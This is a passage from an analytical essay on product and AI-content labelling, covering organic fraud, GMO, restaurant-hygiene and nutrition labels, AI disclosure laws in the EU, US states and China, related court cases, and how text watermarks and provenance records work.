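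Enforcement is even harder abroad. By September 2024, West African countries supplied 42% of American imports of organic soybean meal. The rapid growth worried the USDA, which ordered certifiers to verify crop yields there, test for residues and trace each batch to individual producers, according to the Non-GMO Report's *USDA warns certifiers about fraudulent organic soybeans and soymeal from West Africa*. Lynn Clarkson, who heads an American grain company, told Roseboro that warnings would not stop the fraud because the department cannot punish criminals outside the United States.

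American growers want more laboratory tests at the border. In a statement from OEFFA (2026), an Ohio organic farming association, Ohio organic grain farmer Scott Myers complained that mills test all of his grain on delivery while "imports get bypassed". OEFFA supports the Organic Imports Verification Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026. The bill would let the USDA stop the sale of organic imports that test positive for residues (Office of Rep. Shontel Brown, *Brown and Nunn Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen Organic Import Verification*, 2026). More testing would catch more sprayed grain and dirty cargo holds, but it would not have caught much of Constant's grain if the residues had already washed off.

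The best clues to the scale of fraud come from places where oversight suddenly tightened. In 2018 and 2019 the USDA began comparing expected and actual yields on farms around the Black Sea, among other checks, and at least 180 operations there, or 60%, lost their certificates. After the department stopped accepting certifiers accredited by the Indian authorities, only 1,471 of India's 4,023 certified operations were still certified, a fall of 63%.

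The USDA suggests that these declines may reveal how much cheating and mishandling there was before. They probably overstate it, because some farms will have lost or given up their certificates over costs and paperwork, and the department had singled out both regions because it already distrusted their controls. Constant's share of the 2016 corn and soybean harvests is firmer evidence, but it covers only one man. The figures support the premise that unchecked claims tend to become false, in the limited sense that fraud grew large wherever nobody compared sales with land, but they give no reason to think that most organic food is fake.

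The amount that officials stop also doesn't show how common fraud is. In 2025 they diverted about 12,000 tonnes of imports from the organic market into the ordinary one, while Constant alone had sold about 40,000 tonnes in an average year. The inspector general's 2023 report described the new controls but drew no conclusions about whether they would work. The USDA sends investigators where the risk looks highest, which is a sensible way to catch cheats but cannot produce a fraud rate for the whole market. Estimating that rate would require choosing shipments at random and tracing each one back to the field.

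## Which food and hygiene labels changed choices

The critics' fifth premise is that people understand labels about results better than labels about process, and use them more. Food is a good test of this because governments have put both kinds of label in front of millions of shoppers. Shoppers who pay extra for organic food are acting on a process label, even when the label is false.

Studies that find a label "effective" may be measuring different things. A shopper can notice a label without understanding it, or understand it and still buy what she always buys. Sellers can also improve a product to earn a better label, which benefits even customers who never read labels.

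### Labels on genetically modified food

Vermont's notice "produced with genetic engineering" was compulsory for about four weeks in 2016 but stayed on packages for months. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) combined 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States, collected before and after the labels appeared. On a five-point scale where higher numbers mean more opposition, Vermont's average fell from 3.85 to 3.62, while the average elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27. Relative to the rest of the country, opposition in Vermont fell by 0.28 points, or about 7%.

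The study's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a calculation that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow separate trends. Opposition in Vermont had risen from 3.74 in March 2014 to 4.01 in March 2016, so the calculation compares the later surveys with the level opposition might have reached had it kept rising. But by March 2017 opposition was 3.72, almost the same as in March 2014, so the figures would also fit a temporary peak shortly before the law took effect.

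The surveys also used different questions. Interviewers asked Vermonters by phone whether they supported genetically modified organisms in the food supply, while respondents to the national survey reported online how worried they were that such food was a health hazard. Comparing changes over time removes any constant gap between answers to the two questions, but support and worry may not change together. The share of Vermonters who had seen or looked for information on the subject did not change significantly, so it is unclear how many noticed the labels.

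If the labels did reduce opposition, they may have done so by giving people a sense of control, as Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest. Lusk also told Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that shoppers may have seen the notice on brands they already trusted and decided the ingredients must be fine. The Vermont surveys found no sign of the alarm that opponents of labelling predicted, but they measured attitudes, not purchases.

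Compulsory labels may put the companies that have to print them at a disadvantage. In *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*, Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser (2019) had more than 1,300 people choose among strawberries, apples and potatoes with different labels. Labelling some of the produce as genetically modified raised demand for unlabelled produce. The researchers suggest that once labels are compulsory, shoppers may treat unlabelled food as equivalent to food marked "Not-GM".

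One would expect that result if the notice worked as a warning, but also if some people already wanted to avoid modified food and could now identify it. The experiment cannot easily separate these two explanations. Attitudes don't always lead to action, though. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* reports that students with negative views of genetic modification chose the same foods anyway.

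### The code that nobody scanned

A disclosure can't change shoppers' choices if they never reach it. In USDA's *Study of Electronic or Digital Link Disclosure* (2017), Deloitte examined whether people could use the digital links that Congress had allowed. All the participants wanted to know whether their food was bioengineered, so they were probably more motivated than the average shopper.

Researchers interviewed 40 shoppers at length. All of them either did not recognise the link on the package or did not connect it with information about food, and 29 did not know what a QR code was. One mother who used QR codes to add videos to her scrapbooks assumed that the ones on food packages were advertising. Researchers also watched people try to scan a code, and 85% of them struggled with the apps, some of which buried the result under advertisements. None of the 42 shops that researchers visited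 had a scanner for customers.

The study also shows why asking people about a label is a poor substitute for watching them use it. Of all respondents, 62% mentioned no difficulty that might keep them from getting the information, but nearly everyone researchers observed failed to get it.

Most phones can now read a code through the camera, which removes the trouble with apps but does not give people a reason to scan. UDaily's *To scan or not to scan* describes University of Delaware research on how much effort people will make to learn about a product. In that research, 20% of consumers followed a clickable web link, but only 1% used a QR code, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Many shoppers won’t use QR codes to access GMO food label information* (2019).

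### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grade in the window: A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100, B for the 80s, C for the 70s, and just the score for anything lower. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results.

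In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) matched the inspections to tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. In cities where display was voluntary, scores rose by 3.25 points, although some owners may have been preparing for it to become compulsory.

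Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more generous inspectors. Scores dropped just after the broadcast, presumably because inspectors became stricter. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which inspectors could not influence, and found that they fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

The reported fall in illness made the Los Angeles cards the standard example of a successful label, and nearly 30 places from New York to South Korea have since adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in 61% of the debates they identified. The three researchers had believed the finding too, but became suspicious while designing a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, because hospital admissions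 varied so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect.

A reanalysis used hospital data for 1983 to 2009, along with laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous than hospital admissions. The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced restaurant grade cards in 1998. Contamination at a single large egg ranch seems to have been the main source. Salmonella accounted for 61% of foodborne admissions in the original study, which began in 1995, too late to show the outbreak building up. Cases were already falling by 1996. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

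Ho and colleagues then ran the original model as though the other Southern California counties had introduced the cards, and it produced the same apparent effect there. They also found that the model wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness followed the same trend as other digestive disorders, when one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect of the cards disappeared.

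Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in illness held relative to the rest of the state, but agreed that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. That is possible, but Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none, and cards introduced in 1998 cannot explain a decline that began two years earlier. The reanalysis explains the illness data more convincingly.

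It did not re-examine revenue or inspection scores, so the evidence that customers responded still stands. The evidence that restaurants became cleaner is weaker, because the hospital data had been the main check on the inspectors. Ho's earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge*, gives reason to doubt the inspectors' grades. It covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and describes grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

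San Francisco later worked with Yelp, a restaurant review website, to put hygiene scores on the page where people choose a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that this reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. An alert shown only on the pages of the worst performers reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to receive another, which suggests that owners responded, although both alerts depend on an inspector's judgement.

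### Letters against figures in French supermarkets

In 2016 the French government wanted to choose among four nutrition labels for the front of food packages. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the four, which put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in 40 supermarkets and used another 20 supermarkets without stickers as a comparison.

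Two of the labels rate each food overall. Nutri-Score grades a food from A to E on a scale from green to dark orange. SENS uses one of four coloured triangles with advice on how often to eat the food. The other two give figures for energy, fat, sugars and salt. Nutri-Repère adds blue bars showing each figure as a share of the recommended daily amount, and Nutri-Couleurs colours each nutrient red, amber or green. The researchers also asked shoppers whether they had noticed a label, and had them rank three similar foods by nutritional quality.

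| | Noticed the label | Ranked the foods correctly, before and with the label | Change in purchases of the healthiest third of foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nutri-Score** (one grade) | 48% | 56%, then 89% | +14% |
| **SENS** (one verdict) | 46% | 65%, then 79% | No reliable change |
| **Nutri-Couleurs** (coloured figures) | 31% | 61%, then 28% | +8%, on weaker evidence |
| **Nutri-Repère** (figures and bars) | 37% | 61%, then 21% | No reliable change |
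| **No front label** | | 55%, then 52% | |

Shoppers ranked foods far less accurately with figures on the front than they had with the ordinary nutrition table on the back. Three foods can be ranked in six ways, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, and shoppers using Nutri-Repère barely beat that. The test did favour Nutri-Score, because the researchers took the correct order from a British scoring system on which Nutri-Score is based. Shoppers could often get the right order from the letters alone, without learning anything about fat or salt, but a grade is meant to spare them that work.

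How well people understood a label was a poor predictor of what they bought. SENS helped people rank foods, but it did not reliably increase purchases of the healthiest ones. Its only reliable effect across the four food categories was to reduce purchases of medium-quality foods. Nutri-Couleurs seemed to confuse people, yet it ranked second for its effect on purchases, although its lead over SENS was small enough to be due to chance.

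Even Nutri-Score, the best label, changed purchases only slightly. It increased purchases of the healthiest foods but did not reduce purchases of the least healthy. It improved the average nutritional quality of the labelled foods people bought by 2.5%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It worked best for fresh prepared foods such as pizzas and quiches, which vary widely in nutritional quality, and had little effect on bread, which varies much less.

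An earlier laboratory study of the same four labels found effects 17 times larger on average. Its participants shopped from a catalogue without labels, then a few minutes later from the same catalogue with every product labelled, and they knew that researchers were watching. In the supermarkets, manufacturers could decline to take part, and people were doing their everyday shopping. Nutri-Score performed best in both studies, so laboratory work may be a better guide to which label works best than to how large its effect will be.

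In *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 5,636 American adults in a simulated online supermarket. They compared the stars that some American shops already give to healthier foods with labels that the Food and Drug Administration had proposed or tested. With the existing stars alone, people's selections scored 58.5 out of 100 for healthiness. A label like the one the agency proposed, which rates saturated fat, sodium and added sugar as low, medium or high, did not change the score. A single rating from one to five stars, coloured from red to green and shown on healthy and unhealthy foods alike, raised it by 2.4 points.

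The rating worked about equally well whatever people's income, education or ability to read nutrition information. That is encouraging, because *Evidence on the effectiveness and equity of population-based policies*, a review of earlier reviews, warns that disadvantaged groups may benefit less from food labels. It concludes that front-of-package labels seem to promote healthier purchases, although some of the reviews it covers report mixed results. It also concludes that traffic-light labels have smaller effects than Nutri-Score. Among young adults, *Impact of Five Types of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels on Consumer Behavior* (Guo, Ning and Mustafa, 2024) found the most support for graded labels across 14 studies.

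These trials could not detect whether labels would lead manufacturers to change their recipes, which might be the most important response. Stickers that stay up for ten weeks give manufacturers little reason to do so, and a simulated shop gives them none. A permanent label could have a larger effect than the one measured in the French trial if companies cut salt to move a product's grade from D to C.

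### Whether the subject or the format matters

Nutri-Score and a notice about genetic modification differ in format as well as subject. Nutri-Score is a coloured grade on the front of the package, while the notice is a short statement that companies may hide behind a code. A comparison between them may therefore support the fifth premise less than it seems to.

The more useful comparisons are between labels that disclose the same thing in different formats. A package can disclose genetic engineering in words or through a QR code, but far fewer people will see it behind the code. Nutri-Score and Nutri-Repère both describe what a food contains, but shoppers understood Nutri-Score's single grade and not Nutri-Repère's set of figures. The single grade did much better, so the premise does not hold for all result labels. It is unknown whether the premise holds when process and product labels use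 the same format, because none of these studies tested both kinds of claim in the same design.

Restaurant grades, the most celebrated labels in this literature, influenced customers even though they are closer to graded process labels than to pure result labels. Los Angeles inspectors deducted points for food at the wrong temperature, badly washed utensils and evidence of cockroaches. They scored how the kitchen prepared and served meals, and nobody tested the meals themselves.

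Placement has the strongest support of any format feature. Customers began to respond to Los Angeles's existing inspection scores when cards displayed them in restaurant windows, and San Francisco's scores had a similar effect when they were shown on Yelp. The evidence for graded scales is also good, at least for nutrition, although half the shoppers did not notice even Nutri-Score.

The evidence for a single familiar format is less direct, because no study compared a country that had one label with a country that had several. Some shoppers did not know what a QR code on food was for, which suggests that people have to learn a format before they can use it. In the American trial, adding either of the agency's designs to the existing stars worked no better than the stars alone.

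Claims about how something was made can sometimes be graded. Vermont's law distinguished food "produced" with genetic engineering from food "partially produced" with it. But a grade from best to worst also requires agreement about which end is better. Nearly everyone wants a cleaner kitchen, whereas shoppers disagree about whether genetic modification is bad at all, so assigning letter grades for it would mean taking a side.

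That disagreement also affects how to judge success. A nutrition label is meant to move the average shopper towards healthier food, so it falls short if the average changes only a little. If a tenth of shoppers want to avoid genetically modified food and the rest don't care, a notice could let all of that tenth avoid it and still barely change total sales.

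## What AI disclosure laws require

Most AI disclosure laws in force in December 2026 are meant only to inform people that AI played a part, leaving them to decide what to make of it. Nutrition grades go further, since governments use them to steer shoppers towards better food.

Some AI disclosure laws require a statement that AI produced a piece of content. Others require a description of how a company built its system, or a notice that a system is in use. Only a few require figures on how a system performs, which is what the critics want, and the EU has postponed the most ambitious of these.

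### Statements that AI made something

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It sets separate duties for *providers*, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and *deployers*, which use those systems in their work.

Providers must put detectable, machine-readable marks on synthetic images, sound, video and text. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply, while newer systems had to comply from the start (*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin). That grace period has ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

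The act gives little detail on how to mark content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, provides more. Companies that sign this voluntary code promise to mark most content with both a signed note in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark, because the drafters found that no single technique met all the law's requirements. Plain text, such as a chat answer, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) does not need one.

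Signatories must also offer a detector for their own marks, generally for free. Detectors for plain text are less reliable, so a company may restrict them to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators. An ordinary reader who suspects that an article came from a chatbot may therefore have no official way to check.

*Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (European Commission, 2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that no widely accepted benchmarks for marks exist yet, so providers, including signatories, will begin with their own testing methods, which the authorities can then review.

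Deployers must tell people about deep fakes and some published text. People must be able to see or hear the notice when they first encounter the content, without clicking or using a special tool, so a QR code like the ones American shoppers ignored would not be enough. The code provides free icons built around the letters "AI", including one with the word "generated" and one with "modified". In tests across several member states, icons with a clear word did better than those without.

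The act defines a deep fake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles "existing" people, things, places or events and that somebody could wrongly take to be genuine or true. The duty to label therefore depends partly on what viewers will believe, although the label gives only the origin. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. Under the guidelines, an AI video of somebody resembling a politician making a speech is a deep fake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. Removing noise from a recording doesn't create a deep fake, but heavily editing the background of a news photograph may.

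Whether the seller of the castle picture in the online shop owes EU buyers a visible label would depend on whether they could mistake the castle for a real one. If the picture looked like a cartoon, the seller would probably not owe them one. Deep fakes in works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a discreet notice, for example in a film's credits or an exhibition leaflet.

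Article 50's labelling rule for text covers writing that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. It does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels or private correspondence, so it does not help readers who want to know whether a person wrote a novel or a letter of condolence.

A publisher is also exempt from the duty if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission expects a substantive review that includes at least fact-checking. An AI summary that a newspaper's editor has checked needs no label, but a self-published AI book on climate change needs one if no competent person has reviewed it. This exception is close to the critics' view that people should answer for what they publish, whichever tools they used.

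The exemption for human-reviewed text is also hard to enforce. The code asks publishers that lack editorial procedures to name the responsible person and describe how they organise reviews, but it doesn't ask them to document each review. An inspector who doubts that anyone checked a particular article could find a sensible policy and a name, but no record of a review. The EU therefore waives the duty to disclose AI use on the basis of another claim about process, that a person reviewed the text, which outsiders can barely check.

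The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, became operative on the same day as Article 50. It applies only to AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and only to images, video and audio. The provider must embed hidden data in each file, giving the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also offer a free detector and let users add a visible label. The visible label is optional for users, at least under this act, even on a fake speech by the governor.

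The act's later stages place duties on other companies. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance records in the files people post, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip the records out. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must, where feasible, embed an origin record by default. Such a record would show that a device captured the file at a certain time, which is closer to what the viewer of the fallen bridge needs than any AI label. Under Article 50, by contrast, a platform that only hosts other people's content has no duty to look for marks, though the European Commission encourages it to preserve them.

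China gave platforms that job earlier. Its labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in a file's metadata. Platforms must then check for the hidden label. They call a post AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, possibly AI-generated if only the uploader does, and suspected AI-generated if they find only other traces of AI generation. Unlike the EU's icons, these labels show readers how good the evidence is. A user may ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first explain the user's own duty to label it, and must keep a log for at least six months.

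New York's law is narrower. Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. The term means a digital figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. Advertisements for films and video games are exempt if the figure appears in the same way in the work itself. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the law, so it was motivated by concern about performers' jobs as well as deception.

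### Statements about how a system was built

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data since 1 January 2026. According to a federal court quoted in Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses twelve topics. These include the sources and licences of the data, whether the data contain personal information, when the developer collected them, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

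The EU has a similar rule for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and providers of older models have until August 2027. Under the Commission's template, providers list their main data collections and, for material taken from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list fewer domains.

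Outsiders can hardly check either kind of summary. An illustrator who finds her website on the list learns something useful, but if it isn't there, she can't tell whether the company didn't use her work, used too little of it to list, or used enough and left it off anyway. A developer that trained on pirated books has a reason to leave them out. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from a company, but AB 2013 provides for no audits.

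### Statements about use and results

Other rules require notice that an AI system is in use. Under Article 50, providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Organisations that use AI to read people's emotions, or to sort them into groups by their faces or other bodily features, must tell those people. The European Commission gives the example of a message before a computer game starts, warning players that the game records their faces to detect emotions.

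California has a separate law for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Since January 2026, operators must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human. They must repeat this disclosure at least every three hours in a continuing conversation with a user they know is a minor. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

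An inspector can start a conversation to check whether such a notice appears. Proving that an unlabelled helper is a machine takes more work, but the company's records should show whether it is.

Few rules in force require test results. New York City has enforced one since July 2023 for automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75.

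This is a product claim from an outside auditor, much as the critics recommend, but it covers only one question and doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor figure and keep using the tool unless anti-discrimination law stops it.

The EU will require more. Under its AI Act, providers of *high-risk* systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, will have to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices.

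The Commission had asked for the delay partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. Writing a standard for marking a file is presumably easier than agreeing on what "accurate" means for a tool that ranks job applicants. So Europe's origin rules started roughly on time, while its accuracy rules have been delayed.

Even when the accuracy rules apply, they will fall short of the certificates that critics want. The declaration goes to the employer or bank that uses the system, and the job applicant or borrower may never see it. For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside certifier.

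### Who could check each statement

The table lists the main rules by the claim they require. "Process" and "product" refer to the claim itself, whatever the law's title suggests.

| Rule | Claim | Who could check it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machine-readable marks | Process: AI made or altered this | Anyone with the provider's detector, while the mark survives; for plain text, perhaps only experts | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
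| EU labels on deep fakes and published text | Process: AI made or altered this | Authorities, from marks in the content or the deployer's records | Same |
| California AI Transparency Act | Process: this system made this file | Anyone with the provider's detector, while the mark survives | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| China's labelling measures | Process: AI made this, possibly or certainly | Platforms and regulators, from metadata and other traces | Set by other Chinese laws |
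| New York advertising law | Process: this performer is synthetic | Regulators, from the advertiser's production records | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| California AB 2013 | Process: what data trained this system | Hardly anyone outside the company | None of its own; the state's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation |
| EU training summary | Process: what content trained this model | The AI Office, from company documents | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
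| EU chatbot notice | Process: a machine is answering | Authorities, by using the service and asking for records | Same |
| New York City hiring audits | Product: how often the tool selects each group | An independent auditor with the selection data | Up to $500 for a first violation, then up to $1,500 |
| EU accuracy statements (from 2027 and 2028) | Product: how accurate the system is | Authorities, and customers able to run tests | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

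The EU's rules limit fines to the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small one. A company with worldwide sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. In California, a provider that broke the transparency act every day for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day, though it might count more.

McCluskey's model suggests that the size of a penalty matters less when cheating is easy to catch. An inspector can generate a picture with a company's system and run the detector on it, so a missing mark would soon be found and California's modest fine may be enough. But a false summary of training data could go undetected for years, and AB 2013, which requires the summary, has no penalty of its own.

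### Challenges in court

AB 2013 has also drawn the most direct challenge from an AI developer of any disclosure rule. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California over the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports the company's argument that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the company relies on three amendments to the US Constitution to claim that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow.

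In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the ruling was narrow. Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not rule that the law is constitutional.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July several organisations filed briefs supporting California. The Knight Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that big technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws can break that control. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, and that the appeals court's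 opinion was due later in 2026.

The trade-secret argument raises a problem for every rule of this kind, whoever wins. An outsider would need much the same details to check the summary as a rival would need to copy the dataset, so a summary vague enough to protect the secret is probably too vague to verify. A confidential audit would avoid this conflict, but AB 2013 requires only public posting.

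California's laws on election deepfakes have done worse in court. AB 2839 restricted materially deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged both. AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label at least as large as the largest text on the screen, and in Kohls's video such a label would have left no room for anything else.

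Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025. In August 2025 he also held that a federal law protecting platforms from liability for users' posts barred another California law, AB 2655. Both California laws were about whether content deceived people, which some critics want labels to address.

A 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling supports the same conclusion. The court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It reasoned that these reports would reveal a company's opinions on contested subjects and so fell outside the lenient *Zauderer* test for factual disclosures. "AI generated this video" looks much more like a fact than "this video is misleading," so a law that compels the first statement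 is easier to defend, although xAI's case shows that companies will contest factual disclosures too.

The federal government may also oppose state disclosure rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that violate the First Amendment by compelling AI companies to disclose information.

### Why lawmakers chose origin

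Lawmakers who require origin labels usually say they want to reduce deception. The European Commission lists impersonation, misinformation, fraud and manipulation among the risks behind Article 50, and argues that knowing about AI origin helps people make informed decisions. It doesn't claim that the labels identify deception. The code that goes with Article 50 states explicitly that its labels are meant to tell people about artificial origin and don't assess whether the content is trustworthy.

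Senator Josh Becker, who sponsored California's law, presented the same restraint as a strength. "The goal isn't to tell people what to believe," he said in his office's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). His office conceded that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud. Many people would be uneasy about a government, or a company acting on its orders, deciding which political videos mislead, and the judge in Kohls's case shared some of that unease.

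Origin is also easier to certify. An AI company can mark a billion pictures automatically as it makes them, but it cannot know what captions people will later attach to them.

The Commission defends limiting Article 50 to AI on the grounds that other laws deal with other kinds of deception. Labelling content does not legalise fraud, misleading advertising or the use of someone's likeness without permission. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce the systemic risks they create, and it covers content that falsely appears authentic, whichever tool produced it. A photograph doctored by hand therefore comes under that act but not under Article 50. Prominent labels are only one of the measures the act suggests, so a platform may deal with the photograph in some other way.

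## Whether the AI origin of content can be checked

Authorities can enforce a rule about AI origin only if somebody other than the publisher can tell whether AI made the content. The critics' second premise is that outsiders usually can't. Outsiders can look for three kinds of evidence: a watermark that an AI company put in the output, a signed provenance record attached to the file, and a style that a program has learned to recognise. Watermarks and records exist only if the maker of the AI system cooperates. A program can check style without that cooperation, but a match only suggests that AI made the content.

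### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next token is, then picks one of the likely ones partly by chance. After "the weather was", for example, "lovely", "pleasant" and "fine" may be about equally likely. A watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices. The software calculates a score for each candidate from the key and the few tokens just before it, and candidates with high scores are picked slightly more often. The scores look random to anyone without the key, and the sentence reads normally.

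Google has used a method of this kind, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a version for its Claude models in August 2026. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* that SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher-scoring token advances. A detector with the same key recalculates and averages the scores of all the tokens in a text. This average tends to be higher than chance if the model wrote the text.

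The mark is much easier to detect in a longer text. Suppose, with invented figures, that the key favours half of the acceptable words at each point. A human writer who does not know the key picks a favoured word half the time, and the marked model does so 65% of the time. In a text with 200 such choices, the model picks about 130 favoured words, and fewer than one human text in 10,000 would have that many. In a text with 20 choices, the model picks about 13, and about one human text in eight would have at least that many.

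Watermarking also depends on the model having a choice of words. Android Authority's *How Claude watermarks text* repeats Anthropic's example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work, the *Principia*, where the only accurate next word is "Mathematica". Computer code is constrained in a similar way. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It detected 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56 to 59% of those of 400 tokens. On code it did barely better than chance. Commercial versions may do better, since companies can choose stronger settings and better detectors, but outsiders cannot measure them.

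Watermarking seems to make responses little worse for users. *Watermarking* (2026) reports no significant drop in user feedback in a trial on about 20 million live Gemini responses. In tests on two open models, the watermark affected prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed, but one model's correctness on programming problems fell by about three percentage points.

### Who signs a provenance record

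*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The camera, editing program or AI service writes the statements, ties them to the file with a digital fingerprint, and signs them with a private key. Verification software then checks that the signature comes from a certificate it trusts and that the file still matches the fingerprint, which it won't if someone has since altered the file.

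The company behind the tool usually signs the record, so the viewer is trusting that company rather than the photographer or an independent inspector. That is reasonable when the record names an AI service, because a company has little reason to claim pictures it did not make. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that the industry runs both the standard and the programme meant to certify products that use it.

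### What a missing mark shows

Finding a mark is good evidence of AI origin, but a missing mark shows nothing, since marks can be lost or removed. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges that a passage from the company's own models may be too short to carry a reliable signal or may come from a model released before marking began. In the tests on open models, more than 40% of the marked, untampered 400-token passages went undetected.

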